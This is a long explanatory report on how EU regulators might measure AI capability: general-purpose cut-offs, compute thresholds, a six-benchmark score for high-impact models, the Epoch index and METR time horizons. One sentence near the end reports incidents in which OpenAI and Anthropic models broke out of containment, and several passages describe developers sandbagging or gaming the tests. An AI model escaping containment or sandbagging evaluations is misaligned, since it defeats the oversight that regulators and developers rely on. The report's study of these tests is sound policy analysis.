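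The models in the study have much more even scores than that, so the choice among the three means doesn't change which models pass at any cut-off from 1 to 5, tested in steps of 0.25. The cut-off itself makes a large difference. Eight of the 15 models pass at 3.5, four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5.

Burden and colleagues favour a cut-off of 4.0 as an illustration, because it seems to them to capture the models that users and experts consider truly general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But their table puts GPT-4o below 4.0 on all three averages, so the cut-off would exclude it. They support their claim with a chart of pass and fail results, which is supposed to use the same averages. GPT-4o could appear there as passing only if they had rounded its score up or used different numbers.

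The study gives no margin of error for these averages. GPT-4o falls 0.10 below the cut-off and the distilled model is 0.13 above it. A regulator couldn't defend treating the two models differently without knowing how much the scores would change on a different set of questions.

Another option is to require a model to reach the cut-off in at least three of the four domains. Burden and colleagues see this as more realistic than requiring all four, since even the best models have an occasional weak spot. It could also reverse GPT-4o's classification. Its three published means are consistent with domain scores of 4.16, 4.16, 4.16 and 3.12, which would pass at a cut-off of 4.0, but also with scores of 4.38, 4.38, 3.42 and 3.42, which would fail.

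Zhou and colleagues give some of the distilled model's separate scores: 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for conceptualisation. If the table uses these scores and the two reasoning scores count as one domain, attention and comprehension must average about 3.96. The model would then pass the three-of-four rule with a cut-off of 3.5 and fail it with a cut-off of 4.5. With a cut-off of 4.0, it would pass only if attention or comprehension scored at least 4.0, so it could meet the average rule and still fail the three-of-four rule.

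The number of domains is also unsettled. Burden and colleagues mention three out of four only as one possible rule, and their chart of such rules has six abilities because it separates understanding from expression and logical from quantitative reasoning. Another passage mentions five domains. A model that is weak at both logical and quantitative reasoning would have one failure out of four or two out of six.

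Oddly, a distilled model with 14 billion parameters ranks above both GPT-4o and a Llama model almost 30 times its size. This is probably because the EU proposal measures reasoning and omits all five knowledge scales. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while training a model to reason step by step improves its reasoning even if it is small. On the full set of 16,108 questions, many of which need knowledge, GPT-4o did slightly better than the distilled model, answering 71.3% correctly against 69.8%.

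Leaving knowledge out of the test is hard to justify when the law is about "a wide range of distinct tasks". A model that reasons well but knows little about medicine, law or history will fail at many of the tasks people give to a general-purpose model. Adding the knowledge scales would make the test longer, but Zhou and colleagues have already rated the questions on those scales.

A cut-off of 4.0 also fits poorly with Recital 98. Llama-3.2-1B, which has the recital's minimum of one billion parameters, averages 1.61 in the study. GPT-3.5 averages 2.30, too low even for a cut-off of 3.5, yet many people would say that the first ChatGPT, which ran on a model from the same family, made general-purpose AI familiar. If the recital is a fair guide to what lawmakers meant, the cut-off should be well below the range from 3 to 4.5 that Burden and colleagues concentrate on.

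### The test the Commission adopted

In July 2025, three months before the study came out, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* set two conditions for a model to count as general-purpose. Training the model must have taken more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The model must also be able to generate language, as text or speech, or to turn text into images or video.

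The Joint Research Centre's experts had advised on the guidelines, so the Commission knew about this line of research. It gave practical reasons for not testing abilities. General-purpose models have so many uses that the Commission thought a precise list of required capabilities and tasks was infeasible. It also wanted conditions that were easy to check, because many companies, some of them small, have to work out whether the Act covers them.

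Compute has the advantage of combining a model's size and the amount of training data in one number. For many large language models, the guidelines approximate it as

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. By this formula, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission chose the threshold to match Recital 98, because it found that models of about that size typically take about this much computing when they train on a lot of data.

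The compute threshold only approximately matches the recital's one billion parameters. One of the Commission's eight examples has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold, because it trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, so it exceeds the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Providers may also estimate their compute with a 30% margin of error. A model with an estimate between about 7.7 × 10^22 and 1.4 × 10^23 could therefore be on either side of the threshold, and two of the eight examples fall in that range. A regulator can at least state the size of this uncertainty, which isn't yet possible for the ability scores.

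The choice of outputs follows Recital 99. The Commission argues that models that generate language can communicate, store knowledge and reason to a greater extent than models with other outputs. It also includes image and video generators because they can produce a wide range of content, though it accepts that they usually have fewer uses than language models.

An earlier draft was stricter. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that the draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP and presumed that a model meeting it was general-purpose unless the provider could rebut this. The final version raised the threshold tenfold and reduced the presumption to an "indicative criterion". The Commission explains that the draft relied partly on small models that universities and non-profit groups had built purely for research, and that these didn't represent the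 models the Act should cover.

The Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capability. Burden and colleagues found that abilities generally rose with compute in two families of models, with smaller gains at the largest sizes. But their chart can't be used to convert the Commission's threshold into an ability level, because its compute scale appears to be wrong. The highest mark is 10^22 FLOP, and even with ten times that much compute, a 405-billion-parameter model could train on only about 41 billion tokens, whereas the Commission's far smaller language models trained on trillions.

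Because the proxy is imperfect, the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model that meets both conditions is not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality or cannot competently do a wide range of tasks. A model that misses the threshold can still qualify if it is significantly general and can competently do a wide range of tasks. The guidelines give several examples, all of models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

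| Model trained only for | Meets both conditions? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Turning speech into text | Yes | No, if it can do little else |
| Generating songs from text prompts, including lyrics | Yes | No, if it can do little else |
| Generating sound effects, with speech too poor for a brief conversation | Yes | No, if it can do little else |
| Playing chess or video games | No, because it produces no language, images or video from text | No |
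| Modelling the weather | No, for the same reason | No |

These cases are easy because each model has an obvious speciality. The guidelines give no test for a harder case, such as a small language model that can attempt almost anything but does most of it badly. The legal commentary *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that "significant generality" remains undefined. The compute threshold settles most cases without using the phrase, but a provider that claims an exception has to argue about what the phrase means.

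A provider could also challenge the Commission's reading of the Act in court. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the guidelines do describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, and under the Act's timetable its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

An ability test would be most useful for these exceptions. The European Commission says it may consider benchmarks in future and will keep looking for other criteria that small companies can apply. It could keep the compute threshold for ordinary cases and measure abilities only when a provider or the regulator disputes the result. That would spare most companies the cost of testing. The Commission would first have to publish a cut-off score, a list of domains to test that includes knowledge, and a margin of error within which it would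 not decide on the score alone.

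## The EU proposal for identifying the most capable models

The EU's AI Act has another threshold near the top of the scale, for models with "high-impact capabilities". It depends on how a model compares with other models, not with humans, so a model could outperform every specialist and still fall below the threshold if other models were better. Another of the six studies that the Joint Research Centre released in October 2025 proposes a way to set this threshold with benchmarks.

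### What the Act requires

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". It doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced or how to compare a model that leads in mathematics with one that leads in law.

The official text of *Article 51* on the AI Act Service Desk gives two ways for a general-purpose model to receive the label "systemic risk". The model may have high-impact capabilities, which regulators evaluate with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Or the Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The label obliges the provider to test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model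 from theft. Open-source providers also lose their exemptions.

The law therefore gives benchmarks a role, but it relies mainly on training compute. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, the total includes all compute used to improve the model before deployment, including for fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. By the approximation in the Commission's guidelines, a model with 405 billion parameters crosses the threshold after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens.

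According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may then contest the presumption by arguing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider; otherwise they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. An agreed capability test would give both sides shared evidence for their arguments.

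For models that fall below the compute threshold, the Commission can use the criteria in Annex XIII, which the website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces.

| Criterion | What the Commission considers |
|---|---|
| Size | The number of parameters |
| Training data | Its quality or amount |
| Training compute | FLOP, or estimates of the cost, time or energy that training took |
| Inputs and outputs | Text, images and so on, and the state of the art for each |
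| Capabilities | Benchmark results, ability to learn new tasks, autonomy and access to tools |
| Reach among businesses | A high impact, presumed once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access |
| End users | The number registered |

The annex does not weight these criteria and sets no thresholds apart from the figure for business users. Only the fifth directly concerns what a model can do. The AI Act Service Desk notes that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents, so the Commission could designate a modest model for what it can do unsupervised.

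### Six benchmarks, one score

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest combining several existing benchmarks into one score and comparing it with the score of a reference model. Their basket contains six:

- **MMLU-Pro:** exam questions in many subjects, each with ten possible answers
- **GPQA Diamond:** the hard science questions on which specialists and non-specialists set the human baselines described earlier
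- **MATH level 5:** the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems
- **HumanEval:** short programming exercises
- **SWE-bench Verified:** faults in real software for an agent to repair, cut from 500 tasks to 50 to save money
- **MLE-Bench:** machine-learning projects for an agent, in a shortened version

Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks that are widely accepted, general, public and not yet saturated. As a rough guide, a benchmark should take no more than $1,000 and three days of one skilled person's time. Each benchmark should also measure an ability the others miss. Public benchmarks let developers test their own models, but the questions can leak into training data. Hobbhahn and colleagues would therefore allow the regulator to keep some test sets hidden.

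Every developer would have to run the tests the same way. On the first four, the model receives no worked examples, reasons step by step and answers at a fixed setting for randomness. The MMLU-Pro score comes from one run, and the others are averages of three. For the agent tests, the harness must at least let the model run commands, run Python code and edit files. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that this set-up may not bring out a model's best performance, because they only need to compare models with each other.

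The proposal uses principal component analysis to turn several test results into one score. Suppose there were only two tests and each model was a dot on a graph, with one test on each axis. If models that do well on one test usually do well on the other, the dots form a long cloud rising from bottom left to top right. The first principal component is the line that runs along the cloud's longest direction, and a model's score is its position on that line. The second component is at right angles to the first and captures the largest remaining difference, such as some models being better at one test than the other. The same calculation works for four tests, but in four dimensions.

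Before drawing the line, the researchers standardise each test by subtracting the average result and dividing by a measure of how widely the results vary. Otherwise, a test with widely scattered results would dominate. They interpret the first component as general capability. It ran through the results of 33 models on the first four benchmarks, so the agent tests play no part in the worked example. The formula that came out is

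Score = 2.60*M* + 3.27*G* + 2.30*L* + 1.98*H* − 5.25,

where *M*, *G*, *L* and *H* are the results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MATH level 5 and HumanEval, written as fractions, so that 73.5% is 0.735. A score of zero is average for those 33 models.

GPQA has the largest multiplier because the models' results vary least on it, but it isn't the most important test. After allowing for the differences in variation, the four tests have weights of 26%, 25%, 25% and 23%, which is almost an ordinary average. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore offer a simpler version in which each test counts for a quarter. GPT-4o would score 63.8% on it, and Mistral Large, the model just below it in the full ranking, would score 63.5%. The simpler version seems better for a regulator that has to explain its decision in court, since it gives up very little.

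For GPT-4o, the full formula gives

1.9110 + 1.4355 + 1.0948 + 1.7860 − 5.25 = 0.977.

The study's table lists GPT-4o's score as 0.993, and the threshold based on it is 0.99. The published formula gives a lower score because its multipliers are rounded to two decimal places, which could change the result by as much as 0.018. This matters more than it would in an ordinary research paper because the study invites developers to put their own results into the formula. A developer who did this for GPT-4o would find that it falls below the threshold based on its own score. To avoid this, a regulator would have to publish the multipliers to more decimal places or calculate the threshold with the same rounded formula.

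### The reference model and the staged test

The study uses GPT-4o only as an illustration for February 2025, and suggests that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July. It leaves the choice of model for the regulator to make on legal, policy and risk grounds. The analysis ranks the models but cannot show where the group of "most advanced" models ends.

The choice of reference model matters more than any detail of the formula. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, count as having high-impact capabilities. With o1-preview, an early version of o1, only two do.

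| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.107 |
| o1-preview | 81.3% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 95.1% | 2.792 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.827 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.993 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.942 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.2% | 44.4% | 52.1% | 87.8% | 0.798 |
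| Llama-3.1-405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.523 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.658 |

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing in three stages so that weaker models don't need the full set of tests. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing. The others take GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45% respectively. Only models that pass both stages take the remaining tests and receive an overall score. The percentages are illustrative.

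GPT-4o mini fails the first stage with 63.2% on MMLU-Pro, although it beats GPT-4o on both science and mathematics. Llama-3.1-405B passes the first stage with 73.2%. At the second, it passes the mathematics cut-off by 0.2 points but misses the GPQA cut-off with 35.9%. The rule is somewhat unclear about whether a model must miss one cut-off or both to be excluded, but the study says elsewhere that poor results on individual benchmarks are enough. Llama would fail either way, because its overall score of 0.523 is below GPT-4o's.

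The stages agree with the overall score for every model in the table, but they could disagree for other models. A model that scored 64% on MMLU-Pro, 60% on GPQA, 90% on MATH and 95% on HumanEval would get 2.33 from the formula, more than twice the threshold, but the first cut-off would exclude it before the formula was applied. This cut-off also makes sandbagging easier, since a developer that wanted to avoid the extra duties would need to do badly on only one test. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that a low public score would damage the developer's reputation. That argument is reasonable for a flagship product, but weaker for a model whose customers already know how good it is.

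Llama also shows how far the result of a capability test can differ from the compute presumption. Meta trained the model on more than 15 trillion tokens, using about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold. Under the proposal with GPT-4o as reference, Meta could have used the test result to contest the presumption. In 2025 the Commission was worried about the opposite case. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Out-Law that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had reached frontier capabilities with less compute (*EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*). DeepSeek-V3 ranks well above GPT-4o in the table, which is consistent with his statement.

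### How reliable is the ranking?

The first component explains 69% of the variation in the models' results, the second 18% and the third 6%. If the four tests had nothing in common, each component would explain about 25%, so 69% is good evidence of a shared factor. That share corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.6 between the tests. But the score leaves out almost a third of the variation between models. The first three components together explain 93%, compared with 97% in the earlier research that the method comes from.

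Some of the missing variation probably comes from bad data. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of early 2025, came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. The researchers acknowledge this and warn that there may be similar cases. QwQ-32B-Preview, another model that reasons at length, looks like one. It scored 80.5% on HumanEval but under 3% on each of the other three tests. The table also gives Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, 73.3% on MATH level 5, far more than GPT-4o. The researchers estimated a few missing results from the available ones, which may explain that figure.

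A regulator could have caught some of these errors. Guessing would score about 25% on GPQA, yet DeepSeek-R1 got 7.1%. A score well below chance usually means the test failed to record the model's answers. The first stage would have given no such warning, because R1 got 49.9% on a test with ten options, well above chance. The staged procedure would have cleared R1 at that point, so nobody would have run the GPQA test that revealed the fault.

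Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the table as a proof of concept with many known failures, and say a real version would have to be much more rigorous. They tested how much the ranking changed when they altered the data, using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if two rankings put all 528 pairs of the 33 models in the same order, and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau | Pairs that swap places |
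|---|---|---|
| Random errors, typically 2.5 points on each result | 0.966 | 9 |
| Random errors, typically 5 points | 0.913 | 23 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.913 to 0.932 | 18 to 23 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.799 to 0.883 | 31 to 53 |

For random errors of 10 points, the study gives two values, 0.72 and 0.82, without explaining which is correct. Removing models affected the ranking even less than removing benchmarks. Removing 20 of the 33 models at random gave an average tau of 0.978, and removing 30 gave 0.813.

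The researchers conclude from these results that the method is "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes". The results support the broad ranking, but a regulator needs to know whether a model near the threshold stays on the same side of it. Tau does not measure this, because it gives a swap between two weak models the same weight as a swap across the threshold.

The scores in the table are close together around the threshold. Mistral Large is 0.051 below GPT-4o, so four more correct answers on GPQA's 198 questions would put it ahead. If each of its four results had a typical random error of 2.5 points, its overall score would have a typical error of 0.13, and it would score above the threshold about one time in three. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe errors of 2.5 points or more as large, but results from different testers can differ by more than that. Anthropic's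 and Epoch AI's results for the same Claude model on GPQA Diamond were ten points apart, which would change the overall score by 0.33.

As with the general-purpose threshold, a margin of error within which the regulator looked at other evidence would deal with most of this.

### When the tests run out

A bigger problem is that leading models are nearing the benchmarks' ceilings. The study counts a benchmark as saturated when the three best models come within one percentage point of its ceiling. It described HumanEval as plausibly saturated in May 2025 and suggested that MMLU-Pro was close. GPQA Diamond was clearly unsaturated in February 2025, but leading models have since reached about 95%. That is still more than a point below 100%, so to count it as saturated, the regulator would have to lower the ceiling, which the study allows where some questions have faulty answers.

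A model that answered everything correctly would score 4.90 on the formula, and one that got 95% on all four tests would score 4.39. That leaves about half a point for all the models in between, while the 33 models of early 2025 are spread over seven points. The example can therefore no longer identify the most advanced models. Hobbhahn and colleagues expected this and recommend that the regulator review the benchmarks, threshold and test instructions every six months, with help from an expert group.

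Replacing a benchmark also changes what the score means. The analysis produces new multipliers, so a score of 2 on the new basket is not equivalent to a 2 on the old one. To compare an old model with a new one, the regulator would have to run the new tests on both.

Epoch AI has a method that avoids much of this retesting. Its Epoch Capabilities Index also combines many benchmarks into one score, but a model doesn't have to take them all. The index gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *s*. The expected result is

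1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))).

The curve has the same S shape as in ADeLe, but a computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the published results, without anyone rating the questions. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should get 73% on it, and one with a capability of 130 should get 27%.

Models that have taken both an old benchmark and a new one make it possible to put the two on one scale. If these models score 95% on the old benchmark and 20% on the new one, the calculation treats the new one as much harder, and the scale can continue upwards after the old one is saturated. This requires that enough models have taken both tests and that the tests measure roughly the same thing.

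The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to them. It puts the original GPT-4 at 125.8, o1 at 142.3, and, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra at 167. Epoch AI also reported that month that the leading score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The index would suit a regulator better than the study's formula because it keeps the same scale when tests are added or dropped. But its scores can change when Epoch AI adds results and refits the curves. One edition gives o1 142.3 and a later one 142.7, although the model is the same. With a legal threshold of 142.5, o1 would have been below the threshold in the first edition and above it in the second. The regulator would need to use one fixed edition for each decision. It would also have to check where the results came from, since a poorly run test distorts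 both this index and the study's table.

### What one number hides

A single score of this kind, like Hendrycks and colleagues' score out of 100, lets strengths offset weaknesses. A model that scores ten points lower than another on GPQA but 14 points higher on MATH gets the same overall score under the study's formula, yet a regulator concerned about chemical weapons would want to know which of the two was better at science. In the table, o3-mini ranks above o1-preview because of a 22-point lead in mathematics, although o1-preview does better on the tests of both broad and scientific knowledge.

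The score also leaves out any ability the basket doesn't test, which in the four-benchmark example includes persuasion, laboratory skill and breaking into computers. Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that rankings of models tend to carry over from one benchmark to another, so a general score should be informative about untested abilities. That may be true for ordinary models, but it is least likely to be true for a model trained specially for one field, such as biology. Such a model could be dangerous in that field and still have an unremarkable average score.

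Under Recital 111, benchmarks and thresholds should be strong predictors of generality, capabilities and the associated systemic risk. The study offers evidence on the first two but does not examine whether models with higher scores cause or enable more harm. It explicitly leaves open whether the method is suitable for classifying models as having systemic risk. According to the study, researchers have not fully shown what the components mean, and previous studies found one to three dominant factors, depending on the models and tests.

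Separate results and thresholds for individual abilities would help here too, especially for abilities that are dangerous by themselves. The overall score would then be used only to find models that warrant a closer look, not to decide what they can do.

### A line that moves

Because Article 3(64) refers to the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as those models improve. At each six-monthly review, Hobbhahn and colleagues would place the threshold between the weakest model in the most advanced group and the strongest model outside that group. A model above the threshold could therefore fall below it without changing.

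The Epoch index shows roughly how quickly this could happen. Suppose the regulator counted every model within ten points of the leader as most advanced. If the leading score keeps rising by 14 points a year, a model that leads on its release day would no longer qualify after about eight and a half months. GPT-5 led the index in August 2025 and was 17 points behind Astra about a year later.

There are arguments for lifting the extra duties on older models. The duties are expensive, and they do the most good where capabilities are new and nobody knows the risks. People defending computer networks, for example, can use newer models against attackers who have only old ones. The Act also defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a danger that dozens of ordinary models share may no longer qualify as systemic.

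But a model that could help a novice make a weapon doesn't lose that ability when a better model appears. It may also have more users than it did at release, and someone may have found a harness that makes it more capable. If its developer published the weights, copies will stay in circulation whatever the regulator decides. A relative threshold is a sensible way to decide which new models to examine first. But falling below the threshold seems a poor reason on its own to release a model from its safeguards, and a regulator should ask for separate evidence that the model's risks are low.

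Under the current rules, models don't lose their systemic-risk classification automatically. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP will always exceed that number, so it stays classified unless the Commission raises the threshold or accepts the provider's arguments against classification. If the Commission designated a model individually, the provider can request a reassessment under Article 52(5), and the Commission lists these requests among the documents that providers may submit to its AI Office.

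A six-monthly update would also be hard to fit into EU lawmaking. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to change the thresholds and add benchmarks through delegated acts, which are laws it adopts under powers given by Parliament and the member states. Under Article 97, Parliament and the member states have three months to object to each act and can extend this by another three. By the time a new threshold took effect, the next one could already be due. The Commission might avoid this by treating benchmark scores as technical evidence in individual cases and leaving the numbers out of the law.

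### What the Commission has done since

The Commission has been considering a different compute threshold since at least spring 2025. Regnier said then that many models had probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, that the threshold should change over time, and that benchmarks should supplement it. That summer, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief member states in September on plans to update the threshold.

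LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal list from February 2026 that MLex had seen. The Commission had made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year but had given the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. Tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months.

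The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to delay other parts of it. The AI Act Service Desk marks every changed passage, and its text of 27 July shows no change to Article 51, so the figure is still 10^25.

There is no sign of an official capability test either. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet asked Europe's standards bodies for any standards on general-purpose models. The scientific panel that can alert the Commission to risky models has existed only since June 2026. According to the Commission's announcement, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel met on 23 November to discuss the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, weapons and loss of control. The announcement does not mention a benchmark score or a new compute threshold.

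By then, the AI Office had begun its first enforcement actions and had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke out of containment. It could ask about these incidents without a capability score. But a provider that wants to rebut the compute presumption has to choose its own tests and persuade the Commission that they are good enough.

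## Grading tasks by the human time and experience they need

The score proposed for the EU's most capable models isn't expressed in human terms, so a result of 2 doesn't tell a regulator what work a model can do. Two organisations instead grade each task by what it requires of a person, then test how demanding a task a model can complete. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, uses the working time a skilled person needs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, grades its cybersecurity tasks by the experience a person needs. Both scales can still measure models that surpass the best available expert, provided somebody can write harder tasks and say what they would require of a person.

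### How METR times the work

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems that count as eight hours each.

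| Time a person needs | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the file of commands from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster |

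METR paid outside professionals, who had about five years' relevant experience on average, to do all but the shortest tasks in the same computing environment as the models. It recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for finishing and for being faster than the others. The study draws on more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, times of one hour and four hours have a geometric mean of two hours and an ordinary average of two and a half. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

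Task lengths are based only on successful attempts, and on the longer tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. If three people try a task and only the fastest finishes, that person's time becomes the length of the task, so the hardest tasks may take longer than their listed lengths. Kwa and colleagues excluded failures partly because many had little to do with difficulty. The pay scheme made it worthwhile to give up early and start another task.

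Kwa and colleagues also calculated the professionals' time horizon, using the same method as for models. It came to about an hour and a half, although METR paid people for up to eight hours on each task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because of the same incentives. Even so, a regulator shouldn't assume that the professionals who were timed on an "eight-hour task" could reliably complete it.

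When METR has no valid human times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate. It has since enlarged the set to 228 tasks, and the lengths of 29% of them are such estimates, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley.

### Reading a horizon off the curve

A model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results. It is the same kind of curve that Zhou and colleagues fitted to demand levels, with the logarithm of human time in place of a rating. If *t* is the length of a task, *h* the model's 50% horizon and *β* how steeply its success falls, the chance of success is

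1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

The probability of success is one half when the task's length, *t*, equals *h*. Every doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by the same factor. Tasks that closely resemble each other get less weight, so a large family of similar puzzles can't dominate the result.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) turns the formula round to give the task length at which a model succeeds at any chosen rate *p*:

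*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

METR originally estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. The first horizon is 10.7 times the second. At 80% the bracket equals one quarter, so *β* is the logarithm of 4 divided by the logarithm of 10.7, or 0.585. The two horizons determine the rest of the curve.

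| Success rate required | Opus 4.5's horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% | 52 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

Depending on the success rate required, the same test results could therefore support the claim that Opus 4.5 can do half a day's work or that it can be trusted with a job of a few minutes. On this curve, it would complete 71% of one-hour tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks.

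The bottom rows are extrapolations and shouldn't count as measurements. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each length band, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in their instructions, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

A model with a 50% horizon of a given length can still succeed every time on some tasks of about that length and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Running GPT-5 again would help only with the mixed group.

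This variety probably helps explain why Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is so short. If the risk of error per minute were constant, as in the earlier bookkeeping example, a model with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would have an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The real curve falls more gradually because the model fails some short tasks and completes some long ones.

The 80% horizon is also less stable than the 50% one. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party summary of METR's data as of October 2026, gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours at 50% and 49 minutes at 80%. The 50% figure has hardly changed since the earlier estimate, but the 80% figure has almost doubled. Between the two estimates, METR changed the tasks and, in March 2026, corrected a modelling mistake that had made all the curves too shallow. The newer figures give a 90% horizon of 17 minutes instead of seven.

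### How precise is a horizon?

METR's 95% confidence interval for the original Opus 4.5 result ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's main authors wrote that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that the intervals are too wide to separate GPT-4 (March 2023) from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), although the later model was plainly better.

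The main reason is that the original set has few tasks of the relevant lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, another forum post, counts only 14 between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models of 2025 had their horizons. Because the topics were public, a developer could have raised its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set of tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning research problems that the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, so the high scores may well be genuine. Both sets of tasks are reasonable choices, but a law that applied from a horizon of eight hours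 would cover Opus 4.6 only if regulators used the full set.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of single timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its staff's estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are the most likely to be overestimates, as the highest values in noisy data usually are. One rough correction for this would lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR considers anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction possible.

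A model's 50% horizon can fall even if the model improves. When METR counted every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, though its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Without the failures on short tasks, the best-fitting curve stays high for longer and then drops more steeply, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A developer could therefore bring its model below a legal threshold based on the 50% horizon by fixing careless mistakes on easy tasks.

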